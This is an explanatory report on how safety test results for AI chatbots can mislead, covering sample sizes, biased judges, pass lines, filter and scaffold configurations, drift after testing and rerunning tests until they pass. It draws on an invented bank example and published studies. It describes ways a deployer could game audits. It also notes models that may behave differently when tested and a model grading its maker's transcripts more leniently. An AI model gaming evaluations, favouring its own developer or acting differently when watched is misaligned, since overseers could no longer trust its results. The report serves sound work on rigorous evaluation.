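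Anthropic ran 1,100 attempts, ten in each of the 110 scenarios. Attempts in the same scenario, like rewordings of one request, are not independent, so the bound of 3/1,100, or less than 0.3 percent, is not valid. In a test of how Fable 5.1 operates a computer through its graphical interface, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07 percent. But the test had only fourteen scenarios, and the two successes were in different ones, so the estimated share of scenarios in which an attacker can succeed within 200 attempts is 2/14, or 14 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 43 percent. A deployer can easily add attempts, but writing new scenarios takes much more work, so the number of attempts is likely to be larger and less informative than the number of scenarios.

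Small tests are common in research. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used sets of jailbreak prompts contain 100 to 500 prompts and that researchers often use only part of a set, in many cases explaining poorly or not at all how they chose it. Some published evaluations used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Even if a test uses 150 prompts and half succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42 to 58 percent.

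A deployer can also exploit the fact that failures come in whole numbers. One failure in 49 prompts is 2.04 percent, which misses the bank's 2 percent line, while one failure in 50 is exactly 2 percent and passes. If each attack has a 5 percent chance of success, the bank has an 8 percent chance of passing with 49 prompts (0.95⁴⁹) and a 28 percent chance with 50. The extra prompt more than triples the chance that a chatbot that should fail will pass, and few readers would object to a test for having 50 prompts instead of 49. The effect fades as the test grows. With 500 prompts, the bank could pass with up to ten failures, but it should expect 25, and its chance of passing would be less than one in a thousand.

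### The judge

More prompts will not correct a biased judge. A judge can make two kinds of error, and the usual way to describe them is with two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. For a test with one attempt per goal and a true failure rate of *r*, the average result is

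measured rate = TPR × *r* + FPR × (1 − *r*).

Suppose the bank's judge misses 70 percent of real failures and never raises a false alarm. Its TPR is 0.3 and its FPR is 0, so a true failure rate of 5 percent is measured as 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percent, and the chatbot passes.

A judge this bad could result from a reasonable instruction. The bank might tell it to flag a leak of personal data only when a reply contains both a full name and an account number, so that it doesn't flag every reply that greets a customer by name. The judge would then miss a reply that revealed someone's address and balance. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion for success, which is what the organisation really wants to prevent, from the judge, which applies that criterion imperfectly. They also show that a criterion can be precise without being good, using the example of defining an undesirable reply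 as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which a judge could apply without error.

When real failures are rare, false positives can outnumber them even if the judge's false positive rate is low. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's replies are real failures, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 3 percent of acceptable replies. The measured failure rate is 1 + 0.03 × 99, or about 4 percent, so the chatbot fails a test it should pass, and about three out of four flags are wrong. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of replies, a completely safe system would appear to fail on about 40 percent of goals after fifty attempts at each.

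Deployers therefore have a good reason to check the flagged replies by hand. But if they check only those, they remove the judge's false alarms and keep its misses. Suppose the true rate is 2.5 percent and the judge has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.03. The raw result is about 4.7 percent, of which 1.75 points are correct flags and 2.9 are false alarms. Removing every false alarm by hand lowers it to 1.75 percent, so a chatbot that should narrowly fail passes. Everyone involved may think the review made the test more accurate. To correct both kinds of error, the bank would also have to read a sample of the replies that the judge approved.

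A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it distorts the measured rate. On the bank's chatbot, a judge that never flags anything would be right 95 percent of the time but give a measured rate of zero. Chouldechova and colleagues give a subtler example, in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured rate averages 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second, which implies a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily.

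Researchers have found signs of such differences in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges, one based on rules and the other on GPT-4, often scored a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful. They rarely made this error with other models. Other researchers found that common judges counted some nonsensical replies as successful attacks. These errors make systems look less safe, but other errors could favour a deployer. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. A deployer that uses one model both to run its chatbot and to judge it should check for a similar bias.

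These examples show which way judges can err, but not how large the error would be for a bank's chatbot. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely assess, let alone report, how well the judge performs on each target system. For its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a smaller Claude model as the judge and said it had near-perfect recall (another name for the TPR) but some false positives. Such a judge would tend to overstate the danger. In the browser tests of Fable 5.1, a program inside the test environment checked whether the attack had worked. The bank could check for unauthorised actions in the same way, by seeing whether money left the account, which is more reliable than having a model read the conversation. The bank has no equally simple check for investment advice.

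If the bank knew both error rates, it could rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*r* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

To estimate them, people have to label a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. In 200 replies with a true failure rate of 5 percent, they would find about ten failures. If the judge had caught three of the ten, the 95 percent interval for its TPR would run from about 7 to 65 percent. If the judge also raised no false alarms, the bank's measured 1.5 percent could mean a true rate between 2.3 and 22 percent. That range is wide, but all of it lies above the 2 percent line, so even a small labelling exercise would cast doubt on the pass.

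### The pass line

Even when a test measures the right quantity accurately, the deployer decides what rate is good enough. The bank's chatbot has a true average rate of about 5 percent, so it fails if the limit is 2 percent and passes if the limit is 6 percent. The bank could defend either limit by citing the cost of fixing the chatbot or the error rates of human staff, and the test results don't determine which limit is right.

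The bank can also keep the 2 percent limit and change whether it applies to each category or to the average. Suppose the bank fixes most of its problems, so that the rate of successful attacks falls to 0.5 percent each for investment advice and personal data and to 8 percent for unauthorised actions, while the other categories stay the same. The average over all eight categories is then 15.5 / 8, or 1.9 percent, and the chatbot passes. The chatbot would fail if every category had to meet the limit, because 8 percent of attempts to get an improper refund still work.

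A separate limit for each category seems safer, but it makes a good chatbot more likely to fail by bad luck, which gives deployers an honest reason to prefer an average. Suppose a chatbot has a true failure rate of 1 percent in all eight categories, well within the limit. The bank sends 100 prompts in each category and allows two failures. The chance of three or more failures is about 8 percent in any one category, so the chatbot has a 48 percent chance of failing at least one of the eight. Larger samples reduce the problem, and the bank could use them where mistakes do the most harm. It might tolerate a 2 percent failure rate for rude replies but only 0.1 percent for improper payments. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure to support the 0.1 percent claim.

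The developers of the most capable AI models have published their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which determine when the developer must add safeguards. These thresholds show what can happen when an organisation writes and interprets its own limit, although they are not pass lines for an attack success rate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine had defined capability thresholds, and all twelve had provisions for updating their policies. Most did not rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft, for instance, explained that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts".

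The rules that METR quotes leave much of this flexibility in place because they let companies set their own risk thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

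Companies do revise their thresholds. METR's comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic has since moved to version 3. In the older version, the upper threshold for weapons was the ability to substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By September 2026, Anthropic was using a threshold called CB-2, which a model crosses if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It is unclear from the wording whether the new threshold is higher or lower, and there are good reasons to revise a threshold as people learn more about the risk. But the change means that "below the upper threshold" was a different claim in 2026 than in 2025.

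How a developer interprets scores can matter as much as whether it revises them. Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold covers models that can run deceptive influence campaigns from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight. Anthropic tested a variant of Mythos 5.1, with reduced training against harmful behaviour, on two simulated campaigns. The variant's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive. It explained that the scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and that the simulated people might not react as real people would.

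Both reasons are sensible, and the fully trained versions of the model refused the tasks entirely. However, Anthropic's definition of Tier 2 depends partly on effects on real people, such as lasting changes in belief, so no score in this simulation could have shown that the model had reached the tier. A low score would presumably still have counted as evidence that it had not. A deployer using a test like this can therefore only pass or get an inconclusive result.

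In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside commentary on the system card for the next model, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the second biology threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions turn out well and agrees with the one on biology, but disputes Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. The commentary cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Critics can dispute these decisions because Anthropic publishes its thresholds, many of its scores and its reasons. The invented bank announced only that its chatbot had passed a safety test, so its customers could not tell whether the threshold was 2 percent or 20 percent.

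## Testing a configuration that differs from the one in use

A deployer can choose its attacks well, score the replies fairly and still report a misleading pass if its customers use a different configuration from the one it tested. The strictness of a filter is the easiest setting to change between the two.

### How filters work

An input filter can stop a prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter can stop a reply before it reaches the user. A typical filter assigns text a level for each category of harm and blocks the text if a level reaches a threshold that the deployer can change.

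The content filter described in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rates severity as safe, low, medium or high. In late 2025, it blocked medium- and high-severity content by default in both prompts and replies. Any customer can change these thresholds, but only approved customers can turn the filter off or choose "annotate only", which labels harmful text without blocking it. Microsoft also offers more specialised detectors. The jailbreak detector is on by default, but the detectors for personal information and for instructions hidden in documents are off.

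Google's filter for developers using its Gemini models rates how likely text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* notes that a sentence about a robot punching someone might be rated more likely to be unsafe than one about a robot slashing someone, though many people would consider the slashing more severe. As of October 2026, the adjustable filters were off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses. Some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on.

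Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also uses "low", "medium" and "high", but for the strength of the filter. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "high" is the strictest setting and blocks even text that the filter classes as harmful with low confidence. At Microsoft, a "high" threshold is the most lenient setting short of turning the filter off, because it blocks only the most severe content. A report that says "we tested with the filter set to high" could therefore mean the strictest setting or the most lenient one. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* also includes a "Detect (no action)" option, so the filter might not have blocked anything during the test.

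### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

Suppose the invented bank's average failure rate of 5 percent is the rate with no filter. If a filter stops a share *s* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the remaining rate is

filtered rate = *r* × (1 − *s*).

A strict filter that stops 80 percent of failures lowers the failure rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. A lenient one that stops 30 percent lowers it to 3.5 percent. With a pass line of 2 percent, the chatbot should pass with the strict filter and fail with the lenient one. In the bank's forty-prompt test, the chatbot passes only if no attack succeeds. Assuming each filter is equally effective in every category, the chatbot would have a 66 percent chance of passing with the strict filter and a 23 percent chance with the lenient one.

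The strict filter also blocks some harmless messages, which this test can't measure. Suppose it blocks 4 percent of them, such as one from a customer who writes that the overdraft fees are killing him, while the lenient filter blocks 0.5 percent. If customers send 100,000 harmless messages a month, the strict filter blocks 4,000 and the lenient one blocks 500. The bank will hear from the customers it blocked but not from the ones it protected, so it has a legitimate commercial reason to loosen the filter after the test. Once it does, the passing result is only weak evidence about the product its customers are using.

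The bank could reveal this problem by including harmless prompts in the same test and publishing the share that the filter blocked. A filter that blocked everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. If readers saw that the tested filter blocked one harmless message in 25, they could reasonably doubt that the bank would keep it.

Real filters also stop some kinds of failure better than others. A general-purpose filter is unlikely to recognise an improper refund, because the conversation may look polite. If the bank's strict filter stopped 80 percent of failures in hate and self-harm but none elsewhere, the average failure rate over all eight categories would fall only from 5.1 to 4.9 percent. In a test of just those two categories, it would fall from 0.75 to 0.15 percent. Microsoft's default scan has the same problem as the two-category test, because it covers roughly the same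 four categories as the company's default filter. The manuals from Microsoft, Google and AWS explain what each setting blocks, but they don't give the share of attacks it stops or of harmless requests it blocks, so a deployer has to measure both.

A deployer can also test the wrong setting by accident. In Google's cloud service, filters configured through code use both probability and severity by default, while those configured in the web console use only probability, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. A tester using the console could choose the same threshold as a live product configured through code and still get a different filter. Microsoft lets a single request name its own filter configuration, which overrides the product's usual one. If a test script names a strict configuration and the live product doesn't, the test and the product will use different filters even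 though nobody has changed the product's settings.

### The software around the model

Deployers also wrap models in other software, often called a *scaffold*, which controls what the model sees, how many times it is called and how its answers are combined. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much scaffolds change safety scores. The preregistered main study tested six models, in the versions available in February 2026, on four sets of questions. Each model answered the questions in four configurations, which produced 60,112 scored evaluations.

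| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model receives the question and answers it once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a notepad and a text search | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first can revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

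Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 2 percentage points as too small to matter. ReAct and multi-agent were both 0.8 points below the direct configuration, within that margin. Map-reduce was 7.3 points below it (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. One set of questions tested for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinions. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent for Meta's Llama 4. A deployer that tested these models directly and then used them with map-reduce would have overestimated Opus 4.6's safety on this measure by about 17 points and underestimated Llama 4's by about 19.

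Another set mixed dangerous requests with harmless ones that looked dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1 percent of the harmless requests when called directly and 37.1 percent under map-reduce, which the study counts as an improvement. But Llama 4's refusal rate for the dangerous requests also fell, from 94.4 to 83.2 percent. Adjusting a filter involves the same trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering dangerous ones, but here nobody had chosen to make the adjustment.

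Much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from the scaffold altering the questions. Most of the tests were multiple choice, and when the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras repeated 200 questions on five models with the options restored. This recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four models and none for Llama 4. The bank's customers don't ask multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3-point drop can't be used to predict how its chatbot will perform. But a scaffold that drops answer options could also drop a sentence that matters for safety, such as a limit on refunds, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

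### The form of the question

In a separate exploratory experiment with 4,400 answers from five models, Gringras compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. The format changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On questions about social bias, the models gave safe answers 94.3 percent of the time in multiple-choice form and 99.2 percent in open-ended form. For sycophancy, the figures were 33.7 and 53.3 percent. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in the multiple-choice version, but Opus 4.6 did so most often in the open-ended one.

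The experiment can't separate the effect of the question format from that of the scoring method, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones. Either way, a model's multiple-choice score in a developer's report may differ by many points from its score in a deployer's chatbot, where people type whatever they like.

The choice of judge mattered within the main study too. If Gringras had replaced the AI judge with a program that looked for typical refusal words, four of the five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated. For example, the measured rate at which intermediate steps leaked harmful information was 39.3 percent with the keyword program and 4.4 percent with the AI judge.

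The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold only 0.5 percent. The scaffold can still matter for a particular model and benchmark, because the 0.5 percent figure measures its average effect across all of them, where gains and losses partly cancel out. For DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the best and worst configurations were 47.5 points apart. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The study also estimated how reliably a single combined score would rank the models if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to justify basing a decision on one number.

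The study measured only bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, which Gringras describes as proxies for more consequential risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It didn't vary content filters or give an attacker repeated tries. Gringras, the only author, built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points, still far too large to be chance, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work using software built with a different model. Until then, the study is good evidence that changing the configuration can move a safety score a long way, but weak evidence about how far any particular deployer's score would move.

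### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen deliberately created a difference between the tested system and the live one, whereas the differences in the cases so far could have been accidental. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and had to submit the results of standard emissions tests with its application. Laboratories ran these tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, following published speed patterns. According to a statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met new limits on nitrogen oxides and also attracted enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the test patterns. During a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limits.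 On the road, it switched to a mode that sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standard allowed.

Like a strict filter, the cleaner mode had drawbacks. In the larger engines, which Audi developed, it used more of a fluid that treats the exhaust. A bigger tank for the fluid would have reduced boot space, and drivers would have needed more frequent services. In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the smaller-engined cars, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They responded by making the software better at recognising a test, adding a check for whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does on a dynamometer.

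EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars were affected and that they emitted up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, and the court accepted a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

The rules already required manufacturers to describe and justify any part of the design that sensed conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusted the emissions controls in response, but Volkswagen hid the software that did this in its cars. A week after publicly accusing the company in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such devices.

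A dishonest AI deployer could do something similar with much less engineering. It could recognise an auditor's account and apply a strict filter to that account's requests, using the kind of override Microsoft provides for ordinary purposes. Microsoft's manual shows that this is possible but gives no evidence that anyone has done it. A model might also behave differently in tests without the deployer's help, and Gringras cites research suggesting that advanced models are getting better at telling a test from normal use.

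### Drift after the test

Configurations also change after testing for ordinary reasons. Volkswagen's cars had both modes at once, so the certificates were misleading from the day the EPA issued them. A chatbot's pass can be accurate when the test is run and become misleading after an update months later, without anyone intending it. But a deployer is not making an innocent mistake if it keeps advertising the old pass after learning of the change, or if it tests with a strict filter that it already plans to loosen.

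Vendors make some of these changes. In July 2024, the default setting for the Gemini filters was "Block some", which according to Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. By October 2026, the default for newer models was off. A deployer that had never chosen a setting and upgraded its model in between would have lost the filter without changing its filter settings. The newer model may refuse more requests by itself, so the product isn't necessarily less safe, but the old test can't show whether it is. In its cloud service, Google also doesn't give the configurable filters their own version numbers. It doesn't change the filter for a released model but may change it for the next one, so upgrading the model may also change the filter.

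Giving a chatbot a new tool can affect its safety more than changing its model. Suppose the bank first released its chatbot without a connection to the payment system and, reasonably, didn't test for unauthorised actions. The strict filter stopped 80 percent of failures in the other seven categories, so the average failure rate was 20.5 × 0.2 / 7, or 0.6 percent, which passed comfortably. The bank then lets the chatbot issue refunds, but the filter doesn't recognise improper ones, so the failure rate for unauthorised actions is 20 percent. The average over eight categories is now (4.1 + 20) / 8, or 3.0 percent, although the model, instructions and filter haven't changed. Every statement in the original report was true when the bank published it.

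Even a change of wording can have a large effect. In another part of the study, Gringras compared chains of four calls to a model that differed only in how forcefully they told it to check for bias. Mistral Large 2 answered 89.3 percent of the bias questions correctly with minimal instructions and 66.7 percent with aggressive ones, largely because it became too reluctant to answer even when the text contained the answer. Opus 4.6's accuracy barely changed. These results are descriptive, but they suggest that an engineer can't tell from reading a new instruction how much effect it will have.

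### What a report must record

A reader can tell whether a passed test applies to a product only if the report describes the tested configuration in enough detail to compare it with the one in use. The examples below are for the invented bank.

| Part | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name of a model family | The exact version and host, as stated in the responses |
| Instructions | "Our standard prompt" | The full text, or a code computed from it if the text is secret |
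| Tools | "Connected to bank systems" | Each tool, the data it can reach and the largest refund it can make |
| Filters | "Set to high" | What each filter blocks in each category, for prompts and for replies |
| Scaffold | "Map-reduce" | Every call to the model and the text that each call receives |
| Date | "2026" | The days of the test and of every change since |

The bank should also record in the filter entry whether the filter blocked text or only labelled it, and whether any request overrode the usual settings. It should list any differences it knows of between the tested system and the live one. Whether outsiders can verify that the bank tested the version it describes is a separate problem.

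The report should take the model version from the responses, since labels can be wrong. Gringras's study had to discard 2,000 results labelled Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. Scaffolds with the same name can also perform differently. On the same fifty bias questions with the same model, Gringras's version of map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lowered it by 4. In the LangChain version, every call to the model included the original question. Gringras also cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers, of which only 18.4 percent stated when the evaluation took place.

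Keeping the exact prompts and replies also helps to catch mistakes. Only by reading the text that the models had received did Gringras discover that the test software had left the answer options out of the prompts for three commercial-style scaffolds. The models therefore could not choose "unknown" on the bias questions, and the absence of that answer had looked like a striking increase in bias.

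### When to test again

A bank can't repeat a full test every time someone corrects a typo, so it needs rules for which changes require one. It should retest before release whenever it changes the model or its host, loosens a filter, gives the chatbot a new tool or access to new data, or reorganises the scaffold. Microsoft similarly advises customers to repeat their measurements after adding protections such as filters. After a change to the instructions, a shorter test in every category may be enough at first, followed by a full test if the results change.

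If the bank tightens a filter and changes nothing else, the filter can only stop more attacks, so the bank mainly needs to check how many more harmless messages the filter blocks. But if the scaffold responds to a blocked reply by sending the request to another model, a stricter filter also means that the other model answers more requests, so the bank should test the whole system again.

The bank should compare each new version with the last one it tested in full. Suppose it skips the retest for any change it expects to add less than half a percentage point to the failure rate. If the rate starts at 1 percent, three changes that each add 0.4 points would raise it to 2.2 percent, which is over the pass line, without triggering a test. Regular retests would limit this drift and also catch vendor changes that the bank hadn't noticed. US emissions rules similarly required a new application for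 every model year.

A retest also has to be large enough to detect the change. With 40 prompts and no failures allowed, the chatbot would still pass 23 percent of the time after the bank switched from the strict filter to the lenient one. With 500 prompts and up to ten failures allowed, it would pass about 99 percent of the time with the strict filter and about 4 percent of the time with the lenient one. Until the bank runs that retest, it should present the old pass as a result for the old configuration.

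## Repeating tests and reporting the best result

A deployer that can rerun a test after changing its product can also rerun it when nothing has changed, and publish only the run that passed. Scientists have long had a similar problem with p-hacking. They often call a result *statistically significant* if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. A researcher who runs one planned analysis on a useless treatment therefore has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. With ten independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

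Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the formula is only a rough guide. But Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data can make a researcher more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to conclude correctly that there isn't one. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping participants, conditions or outcome measures to get a significant result. People thought this was wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk", until simulations showed that it was far more serious.

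Language models make p-hacking easier. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a researcher who uses a model to label data and rewords the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. Anyone who reruns the final prompt may get the same labels, so the result looks reproducible. A deployer can get a reproducible pass in the same way, by adjusting its judge's instructions until the system passes.

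### Why small and weak tests pay off

A scientist usually hopes to find an effect, but with too few participants will probably miss a real one and have little to publish. A deployer that uses too few prompts will probably miss real failures too, but it passes the test, which is usually the result it wants. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, point out the same reversal in tests for discrimination, where a company may want a result that is not significant.

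Weak attacks help the deployer in the same way as small tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security company APIsec, gives a formula for how much a clean result is worth. Let *q₁* be the chance that an attack succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q₀* the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

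((1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*))ⁿ.

Suppose an expert's attack campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If a weaker campaign would succeed 2 percent of the time against an unsafe system and 1 percent against an acceptable one, its failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.01. Either failure gives the deployer a clean result, but the weaker campaign is more likely to fail.

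To estimate *q₁*, the tester can run the same attack on a system known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. The invented bank could use an early version of its chatbot that gave improper refunds. If the attack also fails against that version, its failure against the new one is very weak evidence that the new one is safe. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often attacks on them succeed.

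### "No failures found" and "failure rate below 2 percent"

A deployer that reports "we found no failures" has described its test but has not given a limit on the product's failure rate, such as "below 2 percent". *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 sampled replies per model typically contain no failure, "but zero is not a rate". By the 3/*n* rule, finding no failures in 2,000 replies supports an upper limit of 0.15 percent. Kaur calculates that finding no failures on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, almost rules out a failure rate of 1 percent, but a model with a rate of 0.1 percent would produce the same result 59 percent of the time.

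A result that exactly meets the pass line is even weaker evidence. If the bank finds two failures in 100 prompts, its measured failure rate is 2 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is 6.2 percent by the exact Clopper-Pearson method. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this method for harmful outputs.

The same confusion arises when a deployer compares two versions of a product and finds "no significant difference" in safety. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, recorded six safety failures in 72 cases with its adaptation policy and one in 72 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the policy could have made no difference or added one failure in every six or seven cases. *PresenceBench*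 makes no claim either way, but a deployer could truthfully report the same numbers as "no significant increase in failures".

An *equivalence test* would not allow this. An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference, so poor data leave that assumption in place. In an equivalence test, the starting assumption is that the difference is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the tester needs enough evidence to reject it. The usual version, which Gringras cites from research on whether two drugs reach the body in equal amounts, tests each direction of difference separately. With a margin of 5 points, the *PresenceBench* result would fail because its interval extends to 15.7.

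To set a pass line, the bank only needs to consider how high its chatbot's failure rate could be. It would pass the chatbot only if one that fails on 2 percent or more of prompts would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing so few failures. To pass, the chatbot would need a test of at least 149 prompts even if it never failed, 236 if it failed once, and 313 if it failed twice.

This rule rewards deployers for running larger tests. With 149 prompts, the bank could allow no failures, so a good chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 percent would pass only 22 percent of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the bank could allow twelve failures, and the same chatbot would pass about 79 percent of the time. The rule does not prevent weak attacks or a lenient judge, so a deployer could still use either to get an undeserved pass.

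### Running the test until it passes

Suppose the bank keeps its original rule, under which a measured rate of 2 percent passes, and tests with 100 prompts. The chatbot passes if at most two attacks succeed. If each attack has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of that is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 0.118.

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two successes, and 4,950 is the number of ways to choose two prompts from 100. A chatbot that should fail therefore passes about 12 percent of the time. If the bank runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.118)¹⁰, or about 72 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes.

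| Prompts per run | Failures allowed | Chance of passing one run | Chance of passing at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 99% |
| 50 | 1 | 28% | 96% |
| 100 | 2 | 12% | 72% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.6% | 24% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Getting a lucky pass also takes fewer prompts in total when each test is small. With 20 prompts per run, the bank would need 2.8 runs on average, or 56 prompts. With 100 per run, it would need about 8.5 runs, or 850 prompts.

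Both the bank's verdict and its published number would be wrong. In ten runs of 100 prompts each, the lowest measured rate would average 2.0 percent, although the true rate is 5 percent. An ordinary confidence interval around that number would not correct this, because it is valid only if nobody picked the run for its result.

### When runs are independent

These calculations assume that each run is an independent draw, which requires new prompts every time. If the bank reuses the same 100 prompts and three of them always work, every run will have at least three failures and the bank will never pass. If every prompt works one time in twenty, reusing them makes no difference and the 72 percent figure holds.

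In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, matched the majority verdict from twenty replies to the same prompt 92.5 percent of the time. The twenty replies were generated with different random seeds and temperatures. Most verdicts would therefore stay the same in a rerun, but enough could change to turn a narrow fail into a pass.

Prompts within a run can also depend on each other. Kaur approximates the effect with a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If the bank's 100 prompts are ten rewordings each of ten requests, and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9 and the test is equivalent to one with about 53 independent prompts.

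When an attacker adapts to the replies, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages. An independent repeat has to start from the beginning with a different operator or random seed.

### Retesting after a fix

A team that finds a failure should fix it and test again. Suppose the bank's first run has five failures, all improper refunds, and the bank then limits the refunds its chatbot can issue. If this lowers the true failure rate to 1 percent, the chatbot has a 92 percent chance of passing the next run, and the bank can fairly report the new result for the new version.

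But suppose the bank only rewords a sentence in the chatbot's instructions, which has no effect, and runs the test again. If it does this after every failed run, the chatbot has a 72 percent chance of passing within ten runs. The staff may sincerely believe the last rewording worked, since the chatbot failed before the change and passed after it.

The bank can check by running the test once more on new prompts and accepting the result whatever it is, since a confirmation run repeated until it passes is worthless. The chatbot with the refund limit would pass again 92 percent of the time, and the one with the reworded sentence only 12 percent. New prompts also show whether the bank has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the particular messages that succeeded.

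When nothing has changed between runs, the bank should combine their results. Ten runs of 100 prompts on the unfixed chatbot would give about 50 failures in 1,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 6.5 percent. This estimate is much more precise than one from any single run, and it clearly shows that the chatbot should fail.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

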